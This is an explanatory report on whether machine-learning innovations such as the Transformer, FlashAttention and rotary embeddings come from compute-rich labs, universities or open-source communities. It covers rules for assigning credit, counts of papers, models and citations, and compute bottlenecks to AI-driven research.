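# Where machine-learning innovations come from: compute-rich labs, universities and open-source communities

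## The question and why the answer matters

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its best-known products are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to write, translate and program. Two methods used in these models came from different kinds of institution. A group at Google published the Transformer, the basic design of nearly all large language models, in 2017. A team led from Stanford University published FlashAttention, a much faster way of running the Transformer's central calculation, in 2022. People can therefore cite the Transformer as evidence that company laboratories drive the field, or FlashAttention as evidence that universities still matter just as much.

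A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The leading designs before 2017 processed tokens one at a time, and because each step depended on the one before, they made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped this step-by-step processing and relied on attention alone. In attention, the model computes weights for each token over the other tokens, then takes a weighted average of their information. It can do this for all tokens in parallel. Six of the eight authors gave a Google affiliation, and the other two did the work while at Google. They trained their models on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), and the largest model took three and a half days.

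Attention on a text of N tokens needs a table of N × N weights, so doubling the text's length quadruples the size of the table. Standard software wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and then read it back, and the transfers took longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) split the calculation into blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory on the chip. It kept a running maximum and a running sum so that the combined blocks gave exactly the same answer. In a test on a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time of the attention step from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face software and 4.7 days using Nvidia's better-optimized code.

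Both methods are still in use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists them among 36 methods behind two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts FlashAttention's usual speed-up at two to three times over a standard implementation.

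### Innovations and the compute behind them

An algorithmic innovation is a new method that gets more capability from the same resources or makes larger training runs possible. It may be an architecture like the Transformer, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training), a training recipe, a way of choosing data, or a systems technique like FlashAttention.

Researchers often use a narrower measure. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models and the computing behind them, measures software progress by the fall in training compute needed to reach the same capability. If a new method matches the old result with a third of the compute, it counts as a threefold improvement. This works well for many innovations but badly for FlashAttention, which saves time and memory but performs more arithmetic than the method it replaced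 (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion in the GPT-2 test). Counting only operations would make FlashAttention look slightly worse than the older method, so this report uses a wider definition.

This report measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. For example, Vaswani and colleagues multiplied eight GPUs by 9.5 trillion operations per second each, and by three and a half days (about 300,000 seconds), to get roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for their largest Transformer.

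Experiment compute is all the compute that researchers use to develop and test an innovation, including trial versions, comparisons, and runs that remove a component to see whether it mattered. Barnett calculated that the models trained for Google's Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, while those for the university-led FlashAttention paper used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about fifteen times as much.

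That comparison is only a rough guide. The figures cover only the experiments that teams reported, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts; the Transformer paper credits one author with evaluating "countless model variants". The figures also measure the compute a team used, which can be far more than it needed. FlashAttention gives mathematically the same output as ordinary attention, so its inventors did not have to train whole models to know that its output was correct. They used much of their compute to show how useful the method was.

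Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, including trial runs that Epoch AI calls "derisking runs". These are outside estimates for one company, but the gap is large enough to make a model's training compute a poor guide to what its developer spent on discovery.

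Innovations also differ in the stage of training they improve. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up most of its general knowledge. In post-training, they train the same model further to follow instructions, produce answers that human raters prefer, or reason through a problem before answering. Barnett's list covers only pre-training. Post-training generally took much less compute when Barnett wrote in 2025, though growing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might change this. Public figures on post-training compute remain scarce, so the evidence on who invented what is better for pre-training.

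### The three groups

A compute-rich lab is an organization that can train models near the largest scale of its time. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Most companies spend far less. Epoch AI contrasts compute-rich labs with compute-poor companies, and discusses the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI as firms that still have to spend heavily on their own experiments. The distinction matters when reading statistics because many studies record only whether an author works in industry, which puts a start-up with a few dozen GPUs in the same category as OpenAI.

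The second group is universities. The third is open-source communities, which are independent researchers and volunteers who develop methods in public, outside a university or a large lab. Publishing code does not by itself make a method the work of an open-source community. Google released the Transformer code and the FlashAttention team released theirs, but paid researchers at established institutions invented both methods.

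The groups also overlap. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, classify teams as academic, industry or mixed by where the authors work. This is sensible, but it would miss the corporate help that the FlashAttention team received. That team started from code that Nvidia had published, and its acknowledgements list Intel, Microsoft, Google Cloud and many other companies alongside American public funders such as the National Science Foundation.

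### The link to forecasts

Who makes machine-learning discoveries, and with what resources, matters now mainly because AI systems are starting to do AI research. Suppose a company has a system as capable as its own researchers. It can run many copies, which multiplies its research labour but leaves its stock of chips unchanged. Would progress speed up in proportion to the added labour?

That depends on whether labour or compute was holding discovery back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes two opposing views. On the first, labour and compute are complements, so adding one without the other soon stops helping, as when more cooks join a kitchen with one oven. Ideas eventually have to be tested in large, expensive experiments, so a flood of AI researchers would end up waiting for chips and the acceleration would fade. On the second,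 thinking can replace much of the experimenting, because better researchers choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully, and can learn the same things from smaller runs.

Some testimony supports the pessimists. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It also notes that training on human ratings, or training a model to reason, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, yet became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Somebody with few chips can come up with such a method, but showing that it works may take a great many. Crediting only the idea would then understate the role of compute.

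Experiment compute is only one possible limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also consider human labour (if AI systems can do some parts of research but not others, such as picking good problems), the chips needed to run the AI researchers, data, and training compute. Their tentative calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary score of model ability. For AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. They stress that both numbers are uncertain.

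Some innovations save more compute at larger scales, so part of what looks like a series of discoveries may come from using a few good methods in ever larger training runs. Adding researchers without adding chips would not reproduce that effect. Not all forecasting models include these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly leaves bottlenecks in training and experiment compute to later work.

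Past discoveries offer one of the few records of what happened when people with very different amounts of compute searched for the same sort of thing. If researchers with a handful of GPUs kept finding important methods, the case for a hard compute limit is weaker. If the important methods came from places with vast clusters, and could not have come from anywhere else, the case is stronger. It is indirect evidence, since the searchers were human and the models were smaller than those of 2026. (The formal estimates of how far labour can stand in for compute have weaknesses of their own.)

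The answer also matters to governments. Some proposals would cap the compute developers may use, and export controls already keep advanced chips from rival states. These measures directly limit the size of models, but they slow the invention of better methods only if that work takes a lot of compute.

### Three claims that people run together

Liang and colleagues capture the popular impression that ideas used to come from academia, and then industry took over with results like ChatGPT. Their examples of recent industrial breakthroughs are Microsoft's ResNet, Google's Transformer and BERT, and OpenAI's GPT models. This list mixes designs that anyone can reuse, like ResNet and the Transformer, with trained systems like the GPT models, which are built on the Transformer. An impressive system shows that its maker could build and pay for it, but not who developed the methods it uses.

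The popular impression contains three claims. The first is that compute-rich labs build the largest models, which one can check by estimating the training compute of each model and seeing who trained the biggest. The second is that these labs originate most of the innovations, and testing it requires a list of innovations and a rule for assigning credit. The third is that compute causes innovation. This is much harder to test, because it depends on whether the same people would have found less with fewer chips.

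The labs that build the largest models do not necessarily invent the methods they use. FlashAttention is on Barnett's list for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but neither Meta nor DeepSeek invented it. When a rich company does invent a method, its wealth may not be the reason. The Transformer came from Google, but the reported experiments ran on one eight-GPU machine. Google's main contribution may have been to bring eight very good researchers together and let them work freely, or the freedom to run many unreported variants may have been decisive. Knowing that the paper came from Google is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

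Even a strong pattern across hundreds of innovations would not by itself show that compute leads to discovery. The organizations with the most chips also tend to have more data, higher salaries and more engineers. A lab with good methods finds it easier to raise money for chips, so discovery may lead to compute. Academics who lack compute sometimes pick different problems, as Liang and colleagues note, so a list of university innovations will lean towards ideas that took little compute to discover. Such a list can't show that compute hardly matters, because it leaves out the ideas that nobody at a university had enough compute to try.

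### The order of the work

Testing these claims takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to decide what counts as an innovation and which publication gets the credit, since any tally depends on both. Numbers of papers, leading models and benchmark records can then give a coarse picture of the years before and after 2017. Counting the methods used in actual language models addresses the question more directly, but a plain count gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer, so the next step is to weight innovations by how much they improved efficiency. The step after that is to trace where each method's ideas came from, because a method that one group published may rest on another group's work. The results then need correcting for work that companies kept to themselves and for the very unequal numbers of people and chips in each group. The last step is to ask whether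 compute or researchers did more to drive discovery, which depends on all the earlier ones.

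## Rules for deciding what counts as an innovation and who gets the credit

Counting innovations requires four decisions: what to treat as one innovation, where to get the list of innovations, which publication to call the origin, and how to assign a sector based on the authors' employers. Two people can make reasonable decisions on all four and still get different totals.

Two published counts explain their rules. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies partly by their contributions to the ten largest language models with public documentation. Barnett's 2025 list of 36 methods includes work from both universities and companies.

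### Ideas, papers or models

Trained models are the easiest thing to count, since each has a name, a date and a developer. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts them using Epoch AI's database. A model counts as "notable" if it improved on the state of the art, collected many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost more than a million dollars to train. The last criterion is a problem for counting innovations, because a company can add to industry's total by spending enough on an ordinary model, without inventing anything.

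Papers have clear authors and dates, but one paper can introduce several ideas. Cottier and colleagues list 26 innovations with company involvement, and three of them come from the Transformer paper: the general architecture, the version with a separate encoder and decoder, and a way of marking word order with sine waves. Two more come from a 2018 paper on generating Wikipedia articles. Counting papers would give 23 instead of 26.

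Barnett counted the Transformer once but gave some other innovations two entries. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, has one entry for the original paper and another for DeepSeek's version. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text, also has two entries, the second for DeepSeek's validation of a method others had published in 2022. Merging each pair would shorten the list from 36 to 34 and take two credits away from DeepSeek.

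Ideas are the best unit for judging discovery, but there is no agreed way to tell where one idea ends and the next begins. Cottier and colleagues counted prompting for in-context learning as an innovation and credited it to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. This technique puts examples of a task into the text that a model reads so that the model can do the task without further training. They expected some readers to disagree, and reported that removing this entry would make Meta and OpenAI swap places in their ranking. A ranking that changes when one debatable entry is removed is unreliable.

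### Where the list comes from

Cottier and colleagues took their candidates from a 2023 survey article on large language models, then checked which of the ten models had adopted each one. A survey covers methods from many developers, and its choice of what was important was made by someone other than the people doing the counting. But the choice of what to include still matters a great deal. Nine of Barnett's 36 entries are techniques for spreading training over many chips, and none of the nine is among Cottier and colleagues' 26.

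Barnett instead worked from the components of finished models, reading the papers on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. This guarantees that somebody used each listed method, or at least something it inspired. But developers tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett warns that self-citation probably makes the Chinese share of the list too high. The approach also can't cover models whose developers keep their methods secret.

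The choice of models can change which sector gets credit for the same part of the design. Cottier credits Google with layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Barnett lists a later variant, RMSNorm, and credits academics in Britain.

Citations are the third possible source. They cover the whole field with little effort, but they measure how much attention a paper received, and people cite papers for many reasons besides using the method. The totals also depend on the database. Cottier and colleagues compared OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and found that Semantic Scholar reported about 1.9 times as many citations on average. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI's papers and only 1.5 for Intel's, so switching databases raises some organizations' totals more than others'.

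Components of real models are the best of the three for identifying who invented methods that matter, though using more than two model families would help.

### Which publication is the origin

Credit for an innovation can go to the first statement of the idea, the first working version, or the first success at large scale. Pre-normalization shows how much these can differ. In the original Transformer, each block added its result to its input x and then normalized the sum, giving LayerNorm(x + Block(x)). Later models normalized the input first, giving x + Block(LayerNorm(x)). Nvidia researchers who developed Megatron-LM, a system for training large models, found that this small change in where normalization happens was crucial for stable training.

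Cottier and colleagues found several candidates for the origin:

- A 2016 computer-vision paper had a similar arrangement in a different kind of network.
- A paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli contained the earliest use in a Transformer that they could find.
- OpenAI's GPT-2 paper (2019) used it and named the vision paper as its inspiration.
- The Megatron-LM paper cited GPT-2 and Google's BERT, although Cottier and colleagues could find no explicit mention of the method in the BERT paper.
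- A 2020 paper gave the most thorough analysis.

They chose Baevski and Auli, reasoning that moving the idea to a new architecture was itself an innovation. Someone who wanted the first statement of the idea would pick the vision paper, and someone who wanted a well-known large model would pick GPT-2 or Megatron-LM.

The first-statement rule credits the person who had the idea, but it sets no obvious limit on how far back to trace that idea. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard way of keeping a model's internal numbers small, because they could trace it to mathematics from 1943. The rule also gives full credit to people who never showed that their idea worked.

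Giving credit for large-scale success creates a worse problem for this report. Only organizations with a lot of compute can run large-scale tests, so they will get most of the credit regardless of who had the ideas. Using that count as evidence that discovery needs compute would be circular. Crediting the first working version is a reasonable compromise, though the bar for "working" may be very low.

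Rotary position embedding is a good example of how small an innovation can be. Attention ignores word order unless the designer adds information about it, and *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds it by rotation. A Transformer gives each token a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. *RoFormer* rotates both vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. In two dimensions, a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, so their match depends on the words and on the difference (m − n)θ. Position therefore has the same effect on the match between two words five tokens apart wherever they appear in the text. In longer vectors, each pair of numbers rotates in the same way at its own speed.

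The mathematics is neat, but the experiments were modest. On a translation test, the new method scored 27.5 against 27.3 for the original Transformer. It beat BERT on three of six language-understanding tasks and lost on the other three. Su and colleagues admitted that they could not fully explain why their models learned faster. A cautious reader in 2021 could easily have ignored the paper, yet the method is on Barnett's list. The credit belongs to Su and colleagues under the working-version rule, but if proof at scale is required, it belongs to whoever first made the method succeed in a large model.

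### From affiliations to credit

Layer normalization is the clearest test of affiliation rules. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) all listed the University of Toronto as their affiliation, but Hinton also listed Google. Their method takes the inputs to all the units in one layer for a single training example, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. An earlier method computed these statistics over a batch of examples, which made it hard to use on sentences of different lengths.

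Cottier and colleagues credited a company with an innovation if any author worked there, so Google got the credit. A majority rule would give it to the university. Our World in Data describes Epoch AI's rule, which treats a team as an industry–academia collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from each side. Hinton is one of three authors, so Google's share is 33% and the paper just qualifies. If each of Hinton's two jobs counted as half an author, the company share would fall to 17% and the paper would count as academic. The published description of the rule doesn't cover people with two employers. Adding a fourth author from Toronto would also lower Google's share to 25%, below the threshold, even if the discovery were the same.

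Crediting industry with any paper that has a company author works for comparing companies with each other, which was the aim of Cottier and colleagues. It is a bad rule for comparing companies with universities, because every mixed team counts as industry. They also left purely academic innovations, including the very widely used optimizer Adam, out of their published results (though not the full dataset), so their figures don't show industry's share of all innovations. Epoch AI's rule is better for measuring that share because it distinguishes mixed teams, although its 30% threshold is arbitrary.

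LLM.int8() is a harder case. Language models usually store each of their numbers in 16 bits, and using 8 bits instead halves the memory needed to run the model. Earlier 8-bit methods failed once models reached about 6.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because a few very large values appeared in every layer and made the rounding of all the others inaccurate. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) kept those few values in 16 bits and stored the rest, more than 99.9%, in 8 bits, with no loss of accuracy in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

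Of the four authors, one listed only the University of Washington, one listed only Facebook AI Research, one listed both, and one listed the company Hugging Face and a French university. Three therefore have a company affiliation, and three have a university affiliation. Under Epoch AI's rule this is a collaboration, while Barnett labels it industry. A footnote gives Barnett some support because it says that the first author, Tim Dettmers, who is listed under the University of Washington, did most of the research as a visiting researcher at Facebook. The footnote is the better guide to where the work took place, but a record of which institutions supplied the people should include both sectors.

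Head counts also don't show who did what. Vaswani and colleagues credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the older step-by-step networks with attention, and Noam Shazeer with the particular form of attention used in their paper. They credit other authors with building the first models and writing the software that sped up the research. Most papers give no such breakdown, so any sector count has to give equal credit to the person who had the idea and the person who tidied the code.

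A paper's affiliations should also come from its first publication. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to start the deep-learning boom, appeared in 2012 with no company affiliation. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was at OpenAI, and OpenAlex filed the reprint under OpenAI. It also mistakenly listed Hinton under OpenAI and Sutskever under Google. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint, which had 18,199 citations. That was nearly as many as the roughly 20,000 they counted for OpenAI's entire output, although they counted those over a shorter period after publication. OpenAlex also made the opposite mistake and originally omitted OpenAI from its entry for the GPT-3 paper.

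### Companies, compute-rich labs and compute-heavy experiments

Even an accurate "industry" label doesn't distinguish whether the authors work for a company, whether that company is a compute-rich lab, and whether the experiments behind the innovation used a lot of compute. Only the last directly concerns how much compute went into the discovery. The table separates the three for four innovations, using Barnett's estimates of experiment compute and of the combined speed of the hardware.

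| Innovation | Company? | Compute-rich lab? | Experiment compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes, Google | Yes | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| Rotary position embedding | Yes, Zhuiyi Technology | Very probably not | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Yes, DeepMind | Yes | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Context parallelism | No, academic | No | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 |

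Google was compute-rich in 2017. Cottier and colleagues found that its labs led the growth of training runs for much of the 2010s. But many university groups could have bought or rented the single eight-GPU machine used for the Transformer experiments. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, used about 2,600 times as much compute. Both innovations are classified as "industry" and came from compute-rich labs, but only the Chinchilla experiments needed anything like such a lab's resources.

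The six people who wrote the rotary embedding paper all worked for Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen. They ran their experiments on two cloud servers with four GPUs each. The Transformer also used eight GPUs, but Barnett's speed figure is twelve times higher for rotary embedding because the chips were newer. Whether an experiment counts as large depends on the year. Barnett estimates that, among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the compute behind each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown roughly thirtyfold between the Transformer and rotary embedding. Rotary embedding used only 2.4 times as much as the Transformer, so the Zhuiyi work was even smaller for its time than Google's.

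Work that Barnett classes as academic can use a lot of computing power. One example is context parallelism, which divides a long text among many chips so that no single chip has to hold all of it. That work used hardware about as fast as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the total FLOP was much less remarkable, because testing such a method needs many chips at once but not necessarily for long. Another academic entry, on finishing a model's training with especially good data, used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the Chinchilla experiments.

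LLM.int8() depended on other people's training compute in a way the table cannot show. The problem it solved became serious only in models with billions of parameters, so nobody could have studied it properly on small ones. The team tested its method on existing models, so a figure for its own experiments would not include the compute used to train them.

### Checking a published count

These questions are worth asking of any count of who invented what:

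- Does one paper supply several entries, or one idea appear in several versions? If so, merge them and see whether the ranking survives.
- Could purely academic work get onto the list at all?
- Did a method need a large-scale success to earn its place? Such a count can't also show that discovery requires compute.
- Do the affiliations come from the first publication, and what happens to mixed teams and people with two employers?
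- Does "industry" mean any company, or only those that can train the largest models?
- Do the compute figures describe the experiments behind the innovation, or the biggest model that its inventors' employer could train?

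## What papers, leading models and benchmark records show, before and after 2017

Company labs build nearly all of today's largest models, while universities still publish most of the papers. People arguing about where progress comes from tend to cite whichever fact supports their view, but neither shows how many innovations each group produced.

### The largest models

*Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes research that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They found that industry's share of each year's ten biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, on a three-year rolling average.

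They measured size by the number of parameters, which can be a poor guide to training compute. Liang and colleagues note that the large version of Google's Word2Vec had 6.92 billion parameters in 2013, while GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion in 2019. Yet Word2Vec took far less compute to train, because it is essentially a table that gives each word a list of numbers, and each training step changes only a few rows.

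Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, instead ranked about 650 notable models by training compute and examined the quarter that used the most for their time. Universities working alone produced about 65% of these models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have led since 2017 and produced about 81% in 2022. Joint university-company teams have contributed about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s.

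They also left out models that qualified as notable only for wide use or an important deployment. Companies, unlike universities, already have customers, so including products like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E would have tilted the count towards industry, but the shift is large even without these products.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes its model counts from Epoch AI's database, lists 95 notable models of all sizes for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), mixed teams produced five, other kinds of organization produced two, and universities working alone produced one. The yearly total rose from 55 in 2017 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025.

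The totals for recent years are provisional. The full report lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web summary of the same chapter, lists 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. Industry's share is above 90% in both. Our World in Data charts the same database and warns that its 2026 figures are incomplete, so 2025 is the latest year worth quoting.

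Universities also contributed to more notable models in 2025 than the one classed as academic. The full report's list of organizations credits Tsinghua University in Beijing with four. At least three of these must therefore be classed either as collaborations or as industry models with too few academic authors to reach Epoch AI's 30% threshold.

### What a model count can say about ideas

A ranking by compute identifies the organizations that can pay for it, which are mostly companies. This helps show who controls the biggest systems, but it doesn't show where their methods came from.

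Company teams do have better equipment than academic ones. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. An academically led team trained ProtT5-XXL, a large model of protein sequences, on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It was the largest academic model of its type, but used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model.

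A lack of equipment could affect discovery indirectly, by steering academics away from certain problems. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this effect in about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words such as "GPU" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

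This is only a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Academics may leave a subfield when it gets too expensive, or companies may arrive first and make it expensive. Academics' share would also fall if they wrote as many papers as before while companies wrote more.

The same researchers compared prominent papers on language processing. Industry papers often dealt with engineering problems that university papers mostly did not, such as splitting training across chips, saving memory, and keeping training stable. This comparison is better evidence than a model count because it concerns the content of the research. It suggests that universities will be weakest in systems techniques. But a few exceptions can matter a great deal. FlashAttention, for example, is a systems technique produced by a university-led team.

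### Benchmark records

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, for example by how many images they label correctly. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson examined 20 benchmarks in tasks from image recognition to translation and robotics, and recorded which kind of team held the top score over time. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% since 2020.

Eastwood describes the 91% as industry's share, which is a little misleading because it includes mixed teams. The share for academic teams working without a company fell from 38% to 9%. The drop was larger on some tests than on others. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, academic teams held the record 77% of the time until 2017 but have not held it since 2020.

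Benchmark records are a better indicator of innovation than model size, since a team has to beat all previous results to set one. But a team can do that with a better method, better data, or the same method on a larger scale. OpenAI's first GPT model had 0.12 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 175 billion, nearly 1,500 times as many, with the same basic Transformer design. A table of records would credit OpenAI for GPT-3's scores without separating the effect of new ideas from the effect of its larger size.

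Liang and colleagues report an even larger gap. Among 173 notable language and vision models, they count 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams. They use "state of the art" loosely, since by their own description a model could enter the list by meeting any one of four criteria, including 1,000 citations or wide deployment. Some of the 25 may therefore never have held a record. The comparison also leaves out mixed teams. I would treat 25 to 2 as another count of prominent models, with the same weaknesses as the others.

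### Who writes the papers

Academia, by contrast, produces most AI papers. Among 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% to academia, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to industry. Companies are better represented at leading AI conferences, where Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of papers with at least one company author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. That share includes papers that company researchers wrote with co-authors from outside industry.

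The boom in language models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might have changed this balance. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from the artificial-intelligence category of a large public archive and used a language model to classify the authors' institutions as academic or industrial. The shares below leave out papers whose affiliations they could not determine.

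| Team | Papers in 2021 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 5,241 | 62% | 18,335 | 65% |
| Mixed | 2,528 | 30% | 7,441 | 26% |
| Industry only | 729 | 9% | 2,594 | 9% |

Output more than tripled, but the balance between the groups hardly changed. Missing affiliations could distort this comparison, since they affect 4,021 papers in 2021 and 16,462 in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these papers by hand for each year and found that most were academic. Dividing the unknown papers in the same proportions puts the academic-only share at about 64% or 65% in both years. The samples are small, but they show no sign of a shift towards industry.

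Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether the two sectors work together as often as chance would predict. They calculated the expected share of mixed papers for each team size, because larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, a random team of five would be all academic about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and all industrial almost never (0.2⁵), so about 67% of such teams would be mixed. If only 30% were actually mixed, the collaboration index would be 0.30 divided by 0.67, or about 0.45.

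The index stayed well below 1, the value for random mixing, in every major subfield. Maganur and Kejriwal take this as a sign of a continuing divide between institutions, but random mixing is a very demanding standard. Researchers mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so any two groups of employers would probably score below 1. The index would be more informative alongside the same figure for another science.

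Paper counts are fairly good evidence of where people do research openly, but poor evidence of who originates important methods, since most papers introduce nothing that a later model uses. They also leave out work that companies choose not to publish.

### Who gets cited

Citation counts offer one way to focus on important work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared leading American companies and universities over roughly the decade from 2010. Papers with only university authors made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited machine-learning papers. Companies wrote more of their top papers with universities than alone.

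Liang and colleagues found that AI conference papers from 2015 by company-only teams were about 74% more likely than those by academic-only teams to be in the most-cited 10% after five years.

Both findings can be true, because the first is about totals and the second is about the odds for a single paper. For example, if a field has 800 academic papers and 10% of them become highly cited, that makes 80. If it also has 100 company papers, and these are 74% more likely to become highly cited, about 17 of them do. Universities then produce nearly five times as many highly cited papers, even though the average company paper does better. The totals are needed to tell where important work comes from, while the odds are more useful for comparing how productive each setting is per paper.

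Some of the company advantage comes from who is on the team. When Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, team size, year, and the authors' seniority and earlier citation records, the citation gap between company and academic teams shrank by about 30% (from 0.263 to 0.184 on a logarithmic scale). The rest could reflect better resources, better ideas or fame. The researchers also found that industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams, which would raise company papers' citation counts without making the papers more original.

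The latest citation figures suggest a shift from industry towards universities. In Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers, the number written by industry alone fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one was a joint paper that the industry total leaves out. The 2024 list may also change, because those papers have had little time to gather citations. Even if the fall lasts, it could mean that companies are publishing less of their best work.

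### Disruption and novelty

Citation totals can't distinguish a paper that changed the direction of a field from a useful addition to existing work. Liang and colleagues instead tried two measures based on the pattern of citations.

The first is the disruption index, which measures whether later papers that cite a paper also cite the older work it built on. The standard formula is (a − b) / (a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. With a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

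Industry papers scored 42% higher on average than academic papers. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because companies more often propose new network architectures, which make the old ones obsolete. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference may be small in absolute terms because most papers in any field score close to zero. The index also undervalues improvements to famous methods. Almost anyone who cites FlashAttention has reason to cite the original Transformer paper too, and each paper that cites both lowers FlashAttention's score, however much computing time the method saves.

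The second measure, atypicality, is how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. For every pair of journals or conferences in the paper's reference list, Liang and colleagues compared how often the pair appears together across the literature with how often it would if citations were shuffled at random. They expressed the difference as a z-score, the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. If chance would produce 80 joint appearances with a standard deviation of 10, and the real number is 50, the z-score is −3 and the pair is unusual. They used the median score over all the pairs to measure how conventional the paper is. To measure novelty, they took the score of the most unusual tenth of pairs and reversed its sign, so that higher means more novel.

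In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for industry teams on a scale that measures how unusual a paper's reference list is. The scale's units aren't amounts of originality, so the ratio doesn't mean that academic papers were 2.8 times as original. Academic teams stayed ahead after adjustments for field, team size and seniority, but the differences between fields were larger than those between sectors. In the adjusted results, robotics and language processing were about 46 points apart, compared with 21 points between academic and industry teams. Citation habits in different fields clearly have a strong effect on this measure.

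One of their examples of a highly atypical paper applies Bayesian neural networks to uncertain labels in chest X-rays. It combines statistics, computer vision and radiology, so it cites sources that seldom appear together. The work may be excellent, but a new application like this can score highly without adding a method that others will use, while a new method that cites only papers from the usual machine-learning conferences would look conventional. Their example of a high-impact paper is the one on the Adam optimizer, which fits the kind of innovation discussed here much better.

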